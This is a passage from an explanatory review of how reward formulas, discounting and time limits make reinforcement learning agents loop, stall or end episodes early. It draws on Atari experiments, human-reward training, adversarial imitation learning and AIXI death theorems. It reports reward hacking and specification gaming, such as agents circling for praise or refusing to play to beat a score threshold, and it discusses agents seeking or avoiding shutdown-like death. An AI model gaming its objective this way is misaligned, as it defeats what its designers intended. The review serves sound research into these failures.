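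The researchers think something similar happened in Surround, where a player wins a point by trapping the opponent and play then restarts. NGU averaged -9.32, barely better than random play at -10. They offer two nearly opposite explanations, both compatible with this score. In the main text, they suggest that an exploring player prefers to wander rather than trap its opponent and return to the start. In the appendix, they suggest that it loses points on purpose to restart and see more varied situations.

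### Players whose life ends when they win

In *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*, Schmidgall and Hays (2021) tested whether survival and reproduction alone, with no reward, could produce skilled behaviour. Each "organism" is a small neural network with 32 hidden neurons that occupies one cell in a row of 32 and plays its own copy of a game.

At every step, an organism has a fixed chance of trying to copy itself into a neighbouring cell, with random changes to its network. The attempt fails if that cell is occupied. An organism that reaches a death state disappears and leaves its cell empty. If the chance were, say, 1 per cent per step, an organism that lived for 2,000 steps would make about 20 attempts to reproduce, and one that lived for 10,000 steps about 100. A long life therefore has the same effect as an undiscounted living bonus.

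In the first test, the organisms had to balance a pole on a cart, so surviving longer was the same as succeeding. The first 200 organisms lasted about 100 steps on average. Soon after the 300th, one appeared that never let the pole fall, and its descendants filled the row.

In the Atari games, winning ended both the game and the organism's life. The organisms read the console's memory instead of the screen.

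| Game | What killed the organism, apart from the end of the game | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | Losing its lives | It shot every alien but one and dodged that one's fire |
| Boxing, first version | Falling behind on points | It scored only when it had to and let the two-minute clock run out |
| Boxing, second version | A single punch from the opponent | It stood in a corner and kept punching, so the opponent never hit it |
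| Pong | The opponent scoring a point | It found a spot where its paddle could stay still and return every ball |

Shooting aliens in Space Invaders helps an organism survive because fewer are left to fire back. But destroying the last alien ends the game, so an organism that shot them all would die.

A Boxing match ends early if one boxer reaches 100 points. At first, organisms that beat the opponent quickly did well, because they still lived longer than those that fell behind. Later, more cautious organisms did better by staying ahead without reaching 100. An organism could benefit from holding back only once it was able to win, whereas in Road Runner greater skill could remove the benefit of the exploit.

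If only survival counts, leaving the last alien alive is correct play. The endless rally in Pong also depends on an opponent that always returns the ball to the same place. A less predictable opponent would probably end the rally, but unpredictability wouldn't give the agent more reason to kill the last alien.

Schmidgall and Hays found that organisms exploited their environment less when they had to do part of the task regularly to obtain energy. But this didn't always work, as a robot arm that gained energy by touching a target learned to whirl through every possible position. When movement used energy, the arm went back to reaching for the target.

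### Praise for going round in circles

People can give an agent a reason to avoid its goal without meaning to. In some experiments, a person watches the agent and presses one key to reward it and another to punish it, and the agent learns only from these signals. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, examined the records of 46 such trainers. Twenty-seven had taught agents to play Tetris, and 19 had taught them mountain car, in which a car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Forty-five gave more reward than punishment in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game gave more reward than punishment.

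This generosity causes trouble if reaching the goal ends the episode. Knox and Stone use the term "positive circuit" for a route that returns to its starting point and earns more reward than punishment on the way. A circuit can have just two squares. Suppose the goal lies just beyond square B, and square A is one step further away. The trainer gives 1 for every step towards the goal, including the last, and -0.5 for a step back. An agent on B can enter the goal, or it can go back to A, return to B and repeat this forever.

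| Discount factor | Value of entering the goal | Value of circling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | -0.5 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.11 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 24.62 |
| 1 | 1 | Unlimited |

Above a discount factor of about 0.82, the agent earns more by circling than by going to the goal. The trainer punishes every step back, but too mildly to cancel the praise for the step forward that follows. A punishment of 1 for each step back would be enough to cancel it. Without discounting, a larger reward at the goal would not stop the circling, just as a larger reward at the door did not help in the strip game.

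Knox and Stone first tested this with the 19 mountain car trainers. They built a model of each trainer's rewards and let new agents learn from it for 4,000 episodes, cutting off each episode at 400 steps. The agents ended with the worst possible performance for all 19 models at a discount factor of 1, and for 18 at 0.99. Yet for every model, the agent collected more reward per episode at a factor of 1 than at 0. The researchers watched five of the agents with a factor of 1, and all five were moving in loops.

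The original trainers had taught agents that maximized only immediate reward, and they might have trained differently if the agents had also taken later rewards into account. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment, first reported in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. Online volunteers trained a simulated robot to find water in a grid of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 moves. The 42 trainers in the final analysis each worked with one of five discount factors. A session ended when the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps.

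Robots succeeded less often as the discount factor rose. The difference between discount factors of 0 and 1 was statistically significant (p = 0.0006), but the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not (p = 0.44). For 35 of the 42 trainers, the reward model contained at least one positive circuit. At each discount factor, the robots that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of reward to punishment than the robots that reached it.

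Some trainers adapted by punishing more. At discount factors of 0.99 and 1, most of them gave more punishment than reward, and one trainer at 0.9 remarked that the robot seemed to respond only to the punishment key. The extra punishment was often not enough, and it would be odd to ask this of people trying to teach by encouragement.

A circling agent maximizes the reward its trainer gives but fails at what the trainer wanted. A person usually presses a key to comment on the last move or two, whereas the agent treats each press as reward to accumulate. With a discount factor of 0, the agent considers only the next reward, so this difference has no effect.

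Knox and Stone also tried a version in which reaching the goal sends the agent back to the start without ending the task, so that later rewards still count. In the two-square example, with A as the start, the route through the goal now earns 1 on every step. At a discount factor of 0.99, that is worth 100, against 24.62 for circling. In the experiment, agents with discount factors below 1 generally did well, whether the factor was high or low. One type of agent, which mostly updated its estimates for squares near its own position, did worse, apparently because praise near the start kept it there.

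### What a time limit hides

How much an agent gains by stalling depends on how long the tester lets the game run. If the delaying James Bond agent scores at a steady rate for thirty minutes, it has only about 23,000 points after five. Under the five-minute limit that some Atari researchers use, it would score lower than the agent that clears the game for 30,000, provided that agent can finish in time.

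Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde argue against time limits on games in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* In easy games like Atlantis, agents never die, so they score about six times as much with a thirty-minute limit as with a five-minute one. Several leading agents have almost identical scores in Atlantis because they were all still playing when time ran out. A limit also hides the difference between an agent that would have died a minute later and one that could play indefinitely. The researchers trained two agents on Asteroids, and one learned to play indefinitely in all five of its training runs, while the other did so in none.

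A time limit can also let an idle agent score better than one that plays badly. In Tennis, an agent that tries random shots loses far more points than it wins, so it learns not to serve, and the match stays at 0-0 until the time limit ends it. MuZero may have done this, since its Tennis score is exactly 0.00 in the tables that Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues compiled, but the tables don't show how it played.

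In Tennis, random play scores -23.8 and the human baseline is -8.3. An agent that refuses to play scores 0, which is about 154 per cent on the usual scale, where random play is 0 per cent and the human baseline is 100. It would therefore count as better than a human. Refusing is sensible only for an agent that can't learn to win, but the best agents in the same tables score 24.

In Bank Heist, the Atari agent stalled in a different way. A bonus reappears whenever the agent changes level, and the agent spent the whole game collecting it repeatedly until time ran out. Toromanoff and his co-authors saw very similar loops in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham. Unlike the delay in James Bond, the Bank Heist loop led to a poor score.

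Because the agent was trained on clipped rewards, it may not have been able to tell that a large prize elsewhere was worth more than the next small bonus. The researchers suspect that clipping also helps keep the Kangaroo agent on the first level.

One proposal is to let games run for up to 100 hours but stop any game in which the agent goes five minutes without a reward. The second rule exists partly because the emulator has faults. BattleZone, for example, sometimes gets stuck in a state where twenty hours of random button presses neither score points nor end the game.

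The researchers compared two agents with the human world records in 58 games. After five minutes of play, neither agent had beaten the record in any game. After thirty minutes, each had beaten it in one. With no limit on total playing time, one agent beat it in three games and the other in four.

The five-minute rule would end the Tennis match in which nobody serves, but the agent would still score 0 and have no new reason to serve. The rule would not interrupt the loop in Bank Heist, because every bonus restarts the clock. The James Bond agent could also keep delaying if it scored at least once every five minutes, and its total would then depend mainly on how long it survived.

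## When the sign of the reward decides: imitation learners and the theoretical agent AIXI

The wolf's designers chose its time penalty, and people rewarded the circling robot by pressing keys. In imitation learning, a program instead derives the reward from examples of good play, and the choice of formula can unintentionally add a bonus or penalty for each step. Two common formulas rank individual moves in the same order, but one can make agents loop until time runs out, while the other can make them end the episode before they have done the task.

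### Adding a constant to every reward

Suppose that every episode lasts exactly T steps and that someone adds a constant C to every reward. The return of any policy changes from R to

(r₁ + C) + (r₂ + C) + ... + (r_T + C) = R + TC.

The extra TC is the same for every policy, so it doesn't change which policy is best. Discounting changes the size of the extra amount, but it is still the same for every policy.

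If the agent controls how long an episode lasts, adding a constant C to the reward at each step adds NC to the total reward of a policy that lasts N steps. A positive constant therefore favours long episodes, and a negative one favours short episodes. Suppose an agent has three routes: jumping into a pit takes one step and earns 0, walking to a door takes three steps and earns 6, and wandering until a time limit takes ten steps and earns 4.

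| Constant added to each reward | Pit (1 step) | Door (3 steps) | Wandering (10 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| -4 | -4 | -6 | -36 |
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 14 |

The door is the best choice only when the constant is between -3 and about 0.29. If every episode lasted ten steps, and the agent waited out the steps after the pit or the door with a reward of zero before the constant was added, each total would change by ten times the constant and the door would always be the best choice.

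*Machine Learning Worksheet 6*, a university exercise sheet, asks students to prove that adding a constant to every reward is harmless in a task that gives 1 at the goal, -1 at the edge of the world and 0 otherwise. The proof requires episodes of fixed length, as the question specifies. If reaching the goal ended the episode, the constant would act as a bonus or penalty for each extra step, depending on its sign.

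The reversal happens because the agent receives the constant C only until the episode ends. The absorbing state that represents the end still gives a reward of 0. If that state also gave C at every step, every policy's return would rise by C/(1 - g), where g is the discount factor, and the ranking of policies would stay the same.

### A reward from a classifier

Imitation learning is useful where experts can demonstrate a task but nobody can easily write a reward for it. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains a network to copy the expert's action in each recorded situation. Small errors take the network into situations the recordings don't cover, where it makes larger errors.

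Adversarial imitation learning turns the recordings into a reward instead. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced its best-known version, Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning (GAIL), in 2016. GAIL repeats three operations.

1. The learner plays with its current policy.
2. A classifier, the discriminator, trains on steps from the expert's recordings and from the learner's own play. A step is a state together with the action taken there. For each step the classifier outputs D, its estimate of the probability that the step came from the expert.
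3. A formula converts D into a reward for each of the learner's steps, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more of it.

Researchers commonly use -log(1 - D) or log D as the reward. A third formula adds the two together. With natural logarithms, they give these rewards:

| D | -log(1 - D) | log D | log D - log(1 - D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | -4.61 | -4.60 |
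| 0.1 | 0.11 | -2.30 | -2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | -0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | -0.11 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 4.61 | -0.01 | 4.60 |

Some papers define D as the probability that the step came from the learner. This swaps D and 1 - D in every formula, so readers need to check the definition before judging the sign of the reward.

All three rewards rise with D, so each is higher for an expert-like step than for a clumsy one. They differ in how they compare with the 0 that follows the end of an episode. Every step earns more than 0 under the first formula and less than 0 under the second.

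The difference persists as the learner improves. When the learner's steps look exactly like the expert's, the classifier can't tell them apart, and D is 0.5 everywhere. The first formula then gives a bonus of 0.69 for every step, and the second a penalty of 0.69, whatever the agent does.

### Looping and quitting

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) uses a three-state game to show how the positive formula goes wrong. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, which ends the episode. A learner moves from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal.

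The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the learner's, so a fully trained classifier gives it D = 0.5. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps but a quarter of the learner's, which gives D = 2/3. The expert never moves back, so that step gets D = 0. The positive formula turns these values into rewards of 0.69, 1.10 and 0. The paper prints the first two as 0.3 and 0.477 because it uses base-10 logarithms. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44. The detour earns more at any discount factor above about 0.73.

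As in the strip game, the agent can repeat the loop forever. At these rewards, looping from state 2 is worth 34.5, compared with 1.10 for moving to the goal. Further training would raise D for the move to the goal, since the learner would no longer make that move. But the reward grows only logarithmically, so D would have to come within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1 before finishing was the better choice.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) point out in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* that programs usually cap this reward to keep training stable, which would stop it from getting that high. They also analyse an idealised classifier that gives a reward R for every expert action and 0 for any other. An agent one step from the goal can finish for R, or alternate wrong and right actions forever for a total of gR/(1 - g²), where g is the discount factor.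 Looping is at least as good as finishing when g ≥ 1 - g², which is true from about g = 0.618. At g = 0.99, looping is worth about fifty times as much. Human trainers' praise for steps towards a goal created loops in the same way.

The negative formula has the opposite problem. Suppose the goal is ten steps away and a trap that also ends the episode is one step away. A learner that imitates the expert perfectly until it reaches the goal gets ten rewards of -0.69, which total -6.9 without discounting. Stepping into the trap looks nothing like the expert's play, but even at D = 0.01 the reward for that step is -4.6, and the episode ends with no further penalties.

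Jena and his co-authors call these two effects survival bias and termination bias. They recommend the third formula, which they call neutral because it can take either sign. If their idealised classifier gives -R instead of 0 for a wrong action, an agent that loops beside the goal gets -R, then R, then -R, and so on, for a discounted total of -R/(1 + g). Finishing earns R, so looping is always worse. An agent that follows the expert until the last step and then ends the episode wrongly also does worse, because it gets -R instead of the final R.

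This argument assumes that the agent can already follow the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues note that early in training a classifier easily recognises the learner's steps, so the neutral formula gives mostly negative rewards. At D = 0.1, every step loses 2.2. The agent then tends to end episodes early to avoid further losses. The two accounts are compatible because good imitation may well be the best policy under the neutral formula, even if a beginner, like the wolf, discovers ending the episode before it learns to imitate well.

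### A learned reward for being finished

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (DAC) fixes this by learning a reward for the absorbing state instead of assuming that the state is worth 0. The program adds a step in the absorbing state to the end of each finished episode, both the expert's and the learner's. An extra number in the state description is 1 for the absorbing state and 0 otherwise, and in the absorbing state all the other numbers are 0. The classifier then estimates D for the absorbing state as it does for any other step, and the agent's return includes the resulting reward for all the time after the episode ends.

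If D is 0.5 everywhere, the positive formula now gives 0.69 per step both before and after the episode ends. At a discount factor of 0.99, every policy is worth 69.3 however long its episodes last, so the constant reward no longer gives the agent a reason to prolong them.

The classifier can also learn whether a task should be finished quickly or kept going. If the expert finishes quickly and the learner is slow, steps in the absorbing state are more common in the expert's data, so D for those steps rises above 0.5 and finishing becomes attractive to the learner. If the expert never falls over and the learner often does, those steps come mostly from the learner, and their reward drops towards 0.

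Kostrikov and colleagues found that calculating the value of the absorbing state directly, as its reward times g/(1 - g), was much less stable than letting the algorithm learn it like any other value.

They tested the repair on a simulated robot arm with three blocks on a table. In one task the arm had to reach a given block as quickly as possible, and in the other to push one block next to another. People demonstrated both tasks with a virtual-reality headset and hand controller. With the positive formula and no absorbing-state reward, the agent failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations. With DAC it learned quickly. The comparison may not isolate the repair, because the pseudocode for DAC in the paper's appendix also uses the neutral formula instead of the positive one.

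Another solution is to give the learner a reward only at the last step, so that a long episode brings no more rewards than a short one. In *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020), Żołna, Saharia and colleagues use this design with agents that follow written instructions such as "go to the yellow key". A classifier with a memory scores each episode as a whole. They chose the design partly to avoid survival bias, but plain GAIL still didn't work on their tasks. They attribute this to the classifier having to label even the learner's successful episodes as "not expert", so that as the learner improves, the reward for a successful episode can end up as low as the reward for a failed one.

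### Success rates in five gridworlds

Jena and colleagues compared the formulas in five small gridworlds. In Empty, the agent only has to reach a goal square. In DoorKey, it must first fetch a key and open a door. Episodes in these two end only on success or at the time limit. In the other three, failure can also end the episode. GoToDoor has four doors, and opening any of them ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent should open the red door and then the blue one, but opening the blue door ends the episode even if the red one is still closed. In DistShift, the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or touches the lava along the walls.

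The agents trained on 1,000 expert episodes of about ten steps each. The table gives their success rates in per cent over 60 test episodes from three training runs. In the two rows with a constant reward, D stayed at 0.5, so the agents learned nothing from the expert.

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, -log(1 - D) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
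| Constant 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative, log D | 100 | 100 | 93 | 83 | 85 |
| Constant -0.69 | 100 | 25 | 38 | 0 | 65 |
| DAC | 100 | 83 | 26 | 70 | 76 |
| Neutral | 100 | 100 | 97 | 91 | 97 |

With the positive reward formula, episodes ran to the time limit in all five gridworlds, although the expert needed only about ten steps. A constant bonus did just as badly as the trained classifier, so training the classifier made almost no difference.

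Termination bias did much less damage. In GoToDoor, the negative formula's episodes were clearly shorter on average than the neutral formula's, but the success rates were 93 and 97 per cent, a difference of about two episodes in 60. The gaps in success in RedBlueDoors and DistShift are wider and in the same direction. The imbalance between the two biases makes sense in tasks this short, because an agent that quits early can avoid only a few steps' worth of penalties, while one that loops can collect a bonus until time runs out.

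The results with a constant penalty show what a bias can achieve with no knowledge of the task. In Empty, the agent could stop the penalties only by reaching the goal, and it succeeded every time. In DoorKey the incentive was the same, but the agent had to discover the key and the door by chance, so it succeeded in only a quarter of its episodes. In RedBlueDoors it never succeeded, presumably because opening the blue door first ends the penalties sooner. Jena and colleagues say that in GoToDoor the agent went to the nearest door, which would be the red one a quarter of the time. Their text gives a success rate of 25 per cent, but their table gives 38 per cent.

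DAC's 26 per cent in GoToDoor is also about what an agent would get by opening a door at random. Jena and colleagues had predicted this. The absorbing state looks the same however the agent reached it, and the expert always reached it, so the agent receives the same stream of rewards after a wrong ending as after a right one. At 0.69 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, that stream is worth 68.6, and an agent that opens the wrong door loses only the reward for a single expert-like step. Jena and colleagues tested their own version of DAC, which used a different learning algorithm from the original, so the low scores are stronger evidence against using a single shared absorbing state than against the original program.

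### When a bias passes for skill

In Hopper, a standard test with a simulated one-legged robot, an episode ends when the robot falls over. Kostrikov and colleagues rewarded an agent using the positive formula and an untrained classifier that output 0.5 for every step. The agent never saw a demonstration, but it scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score and more than behavioural cloning achieved. Someone who saw only that score could easily have credited it to imitation. The standard task gives one point for each step the robot stays up, for at most 1,000 steps, so the agent may have done little more than stay upright.

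This makes it hard to interpret a study that seems to contradict the gridworld results. Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, tested eight formulas on six simulated control tasks. These are the scores for the three formulas above with five demonstrations, on a scale where 1 appears to be the expert's level:

| Task | Positive | Negative | Neutral |
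|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| BipedalWalker | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Hopper | 1.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Walker2d | 1.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Reacher | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Wang concludes that survival bias may be less widespread than people imagine and that termination bias is much more common. But in the first four tasks an episode can end early, usually because the robot falls, so a reward for staying alive encourages the right behavior. In the standard versions of HalfCheetah and Reacher, every episode has the same length and all three formulas do about equally well, as expected if the sign matters mainly through its effect on episode length. The study includes no task that the agent should end quickly, so it can't show whether the positive formula would fail on one. Kostrikov and colleagues had already observed that the positive formula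 works well where agents need a survival bonus.

In Wang's BipedalWalker tests, the neutral formula did poorly with one reinforcement learning algorithm (PPO) but very well with another (TD3), while the negative formula failed with both. A learner can therefore overcome the neutral formula's early losses. Positive rewards, however, don't guarantee success. Rewards of D, D² or the square root of D, which run from 0 to 1, worked on all six tasks, but e^D, which runs from 1 to 2.72, failed in Ant and scored only 0.56 in Hopper and 0.24 in Walker2d. Wang suspects that a reward of at least 1, even for steps that look nothing like the expert's, disrupts early learning. With e^D, an agent could earn more than a third of the maximum reward per step just by staying up.

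*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) presents a set of small diagnostic tasks, two of which use the same three states. The agent can move back and forth between the first two states until a ten-step limit, or move from the second to a terminal state. It should avoid the terminal state in EarlyTerm+, where every reward is 1, and reach it as soon as possible in EarlyTerm-, where every reward is -1. An agent that always prolongs episodes gets a perfect score on EarlyTerm+ but fails EarlyTerm-, so using both tests can expose a bias that EarlyTerm+ alone would reward.

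Freire and colleagues ran three published implementations of GAIL on both tasks, with 15 training runs each. Two of them matched the expert in EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random play in EarlyTerm-. The third did the reverse. All three had demonstrations of optimal behaviour in a game with a single real decision. A researcher who tested one implementation on only one task could have reported either full success or complete failure, depending on the task.

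They also tested a program that learns a reward from comparisons. It receives pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour, each labelled with the better clip, and fits a reward that agrees with the labels. On both EarlyTerm tasks, its results ranged from expert level to random play. Within each task, all clips have the same length and every true reward is equal, so no clip is better than another, and the program keeps whatever reward its network happened to start with.

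The two-line proof suggests that this problem extends beyond the toy game. Adding a constant to every reward changes the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so comparing the clips cannot determine the constant. If the agent can end its episodes early or late, its behaviour may depend on that constant.

### AIXI and the missing probability

A similar hidden zero appears in the theory of AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment that could have produced its experience, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected total of discounted future rewards. No computer can run AIXI, but its definition is precise enough to prove theorems about it.

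AIXI predicts its next percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. Some of the programs it considers stop producing percepts, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. The probabilities AIXI assigns to the possible percepts may therefore add up to less than 1, forming what is called a semimeasure. For example, if it assigns 0.6 to one percept, 0.3 to another and 0 to all others, a probability of 0.1 is missing.

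In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing 0.1 as the probability that the agent dies. An agent in this theory is a rule that picks an action after each percept, so it can't act again if no percept arrives.

They then prove that this kind of death is equivalent to a state with a reward of 0. To any environment with missing probability, they add a special death percept that has the missing probability, carries a reward of 0 and repeats forever once it occurs. The probabilities now add up to 1, and the value of every policy stays the same because each new term in the sum is a probability multiplied by 0. An agent that maximises value will therefore behave as if death had a reward of 0, although nothing in its definition sets that reward.

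Two further theorems concern AIμ, a simpler agent that knows its true environment from the start. If rewards are never negative, AIμ avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death. If they are always negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Both results assume that rewards are bounded, that at least one action has a value other than 0, and that nobody has added a death state with a reward of its own.

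AIXI's rewards usually range from 0 to 1. If the range is shifted to -1 to 0, an agent that earned 0.8 per step, near the top of the scale, earns -0.2 instead, and death becomes the better option because it counts as a reward of 0. The same shift would not change the agent's behaviour in environments without missing probability, just as it does not in episodes of fixed length.

The theorems don't cover risky actions, but a small example can. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe an environment with a safe action that gives a reward of 1 and a risky action that has a reward of 2 but ends everything half the time, before the agent receives that reward. Each further step halves the weight of a reward, starting at one half. They calculate that always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk 2/3. Adding a constant c to both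 rewards makes these values 1 + c and (2 + c)/3:

| Constant added | Rewards, safe and risky | Value of playing safe | Value of taking the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| -0.5 | 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| -1 | 0 and 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| -3 | -2 and -1 | -2 | -0.33 |

With a constant of -1, no reward is negative, yet the agent should accept a 50% chance of death at every step, because smaller rewards give it less to lose by dying. Non-negative rewards ensure only that it avoids certain death.

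### An agent that survives learns that it is safe

AIXI itself doesn't know its environment, and its estimate of the danger can be badly wrong. Suppose it starts with two equally likely hypotheses that differ only in that one includes a 10 per cent risk of death at every step and the other includes none. Surviving a step is slightly more likely under the safe hypothesis, so each step the agent survives shifts the odds towards safety. Only its own death could count as evidence the other way, and it can't learn from that. Even if the risk is real, the odds in favour of safety are about 8 to 1 after 20 steps and about 190 to 1 after 50.

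Martin and colleagues prove that, if the true environment is computable, AIXI's estimate of the risk along the course of action it takes falls to zero in the long run. The estimate for actions it never tries may stay high, since an agent that never jumps off a cliff has no evidence that it would survive the fall.

They tentatively suggest that negative rewards could serve as a safety mechanism, since an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so. They concede that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself would be hard. Their result about learning also implies that if AIXI tried a method that was likely to kill it and happened to survive, it would become more confident that the method was harmless, and the negative rewards would give it less reason to try again.

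All of this depends on treating missing probability as death. Wyeth and Hutter (Hutter also worked on the 2016 paper) know of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide. A program that stops making predictions may be a poor predictor, in which case the missing 0.1 means the agent has no idea what comes next. They propose treating the missing probability as total ignorance and calculating expected values with the Choquet integral, a tool from imprecise probability theory. Here, using the integral amounts to assuming that whatever the agent can't predict will turn out as badly as possible.

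If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation is an endless run of zeros, which the agent values exactly as it would value death. If rewards lie between -1 and 0, the worst continuation gives -1 forever. The agent then avoids missing probability again, and shifting all the rewards no longer makes the agent seek it.

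## Which changes to the reward remove the behaviour

If an agent dies early because it is penalised at every step, the obvious fix is to penalise death more. A designer can also reward the agent for staying alive or for progress towards the goal, or take away its control over when the episode ends. Each of these works only under certain conditions, and most can cause a new kind of stalling or early death. Banning a button, as Antithesis did in Tetris, is simpler, but the designer has to know which button to ban.

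### How large a penalty for dying has to be

Suppose each step costs c, the good ending is worth G, and reaching it takes d more steps than reaching the nearest death. With discount factor g, playing on is better than dying if the penalty K for dying satisfies

K > c(1 - g^d)/(1 - g) - g^d G

or, without discounting, K > cd - G. On the strip of squares at g = 0.9, the penalty for the pit has to exceed 1.28.

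A designer who doesn't know the distances can set the penalty for the bad ending above c/(1 - g), the discounted total of losing c on every step forever. This is enough on any map where the good ending is worth at least 0. The threshold is 10c at g = 0.9 and 100c at g = 0.99. Without discounting, it is c times the maximum number of steps. Such a penalty also works for an agent that hasn't found the good ending yet. On the textbook grid, even Hahsler's aimless policy would have beaten walking straight to the bad exit if the penalty there had been more than 3.88.

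In *Simulating, Fast and Slow* (2024), Bakker, Massoli and colleagues set a penalty that made every failed episode score worse than any success. They trained a program to find good settings for slow simulators, such as the best position for an antenna, with as few simulator calls as possible. Each call gave a reward of -1 and every other step gave 0, so without a penalty the program could have scored a perfect 0 by never calling the simulator and never finding anything. An episode ended when the program reached its target, after 1,000 steps, or after L simulator calls. If time ran out after l calls, the program lost a further L - l + 1 points. If it used all L calls without reaching the target, it lost 1 more point. Every failed episode therefore totalled -(L + 1), one point below the worst possible success. With a limit of 50 calls, a program that timed out after 12 lost another 39 points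 and finished on -51.

This design works only if rewards are not discounted. With a discount factor of g = 0.99, a penalty of 51 that arrives after 1,000 steps counts for only about 0.002 at the start, while a single early call loses a full point, so doing nothing would again be the best policy. The design also gives every failure the same return, so a near miss scores no better than a hopeless attempt.

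As in Skiing, a distant penalty has little effect on the agent's choices. With a discount factor of g = 0.99, a 100-point penalty for a fall 300 steps from now is discounted to 4.9 points, so an agent would accept the fall for an immediate gain of 10.

Reward clipping can make the penalty useless. If a program clips every reward on the strip to between -1 and 1, the door's reward falls from 15 to 1, but each move still has a reward of -1. Even at g = 0.99, going to the door is now worth -8.66. The pit's penalty would have to be larger than 8.66 to make the door the better choice, but clipping limits it to 1. If the penalty is no larger than 15, dividing every reward by 15 would fit them into the same range without changing the best policy.

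### When the penalty is too large

A large penalty for failure can teach an agent to do nothing. Suppose a robot earns 1 for each step it walks, falls with probability p on each step and loses K when it falls, which ends the episode. Standing still is safe and earns 0, so walking is worthwhile only if K is less than 1/p. That limit is 100 for a skilled robot that falls on 1 per cent of its steps, but only 5 for a beginner that falls on 20 per cent. With a penalty of 20, the skilled robot still does better by walking, but the beginner does better by standing still and so gets no practice at walking. The size of the penalty can also disrupt learning itself, which may have contributed to the repeated quick deaths in Road Runner.

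Another difficulty is that a penalty arrives with the last action, even if earlier actions caused the ending. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2022) models an outside observer who can stop the agent, such as an uncomfortable passenger in a self-driving car. The observer adds up hidden costs of the agent's actions and becomes more likely to intervene as the total grows. The agent estimates these costs from the steps on which the observer did or did not intervene. It keeps a running total of its estimates and discounts future rewards more heavily when an interruption looks likely.

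"Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator" reports significantly better results from teaching the agent to predict when an outside observer will interrupt it than from penalising termination directly, both in small Atari-like games and in a driving game. The paper assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, so an interruption can never increase the agent's total reward. If rewards were negative, better predictions of the observer would help the agent get itself stopped.

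### A bonus for staying alive

A living bonus larger than the penalty for each step also removes the reason to die early, because each step now brings a net gain. With a discount factor of g, a bonus of b per step adds up to b/(1 - g) if it continues forever, and the agent loses that amount when the episode ends. At g = 0.99, a bonus of 1 therefore acts much like a penalty of 100 for ending the episode. Unlike a penalty attached only to bad endings, the bonus makes the agent avoid good endings too. It suits a robot that should keep its balance for as long as possible, but not an agent whose task ends when it goes through a door.

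Even a robot that should keep going may respond to the bonus by standing still. Suppose it gets b for each step on which it begins upright, and walking earns a further w per step but carries a probability p of a fall that ends the episode. Standing still forever is worth b/(1 - g). Walking is worth (b + w)/(1 - g(1 - p)), so it is better only when

w > bgp/(1 - g).

With a bonus of 1 and g = 0.99, walking has to earn the following amounts:

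| Chance of falling per step | Extra reward per step that makes walking worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.99 |
| 5% | 4.95 |
| 20% | 19.80 |

Halving the bonus halves these amounts, so a bonus only slightly above the ordinary cost of a step does the least harm. Raising g increases them steeply, which helps explain why Pardo and colleagues' undiscounted agent stayed in place.

### The pendulum that learns to fall

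*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues, 2019) plots how ending episodes early changes what a learner finds. The paper uses an inverted pendulum, a rod that has to balance upright on its pivot. The controller applies a turning force equal to θ times the tilt angle, and its penalty at each step is the square of the tilt angle plus the square of the force. Because θ is the only number to learn, a single curve of average penalty against θ shows the whole problem. The deepest dip in the curve is the best policy, and any other dip is a local optimum.

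When episodes have a fixed length, the deepest dip is at about θ = -0.1, where the controller pushes against the tilt just hard enough to offset gravity. A shallower dip is near θ = 0, where the controller does nothing and lets the pendulum hang down. Hämäläinen and his co-authors compare this to a simulated person who rests on the ground to save effort.

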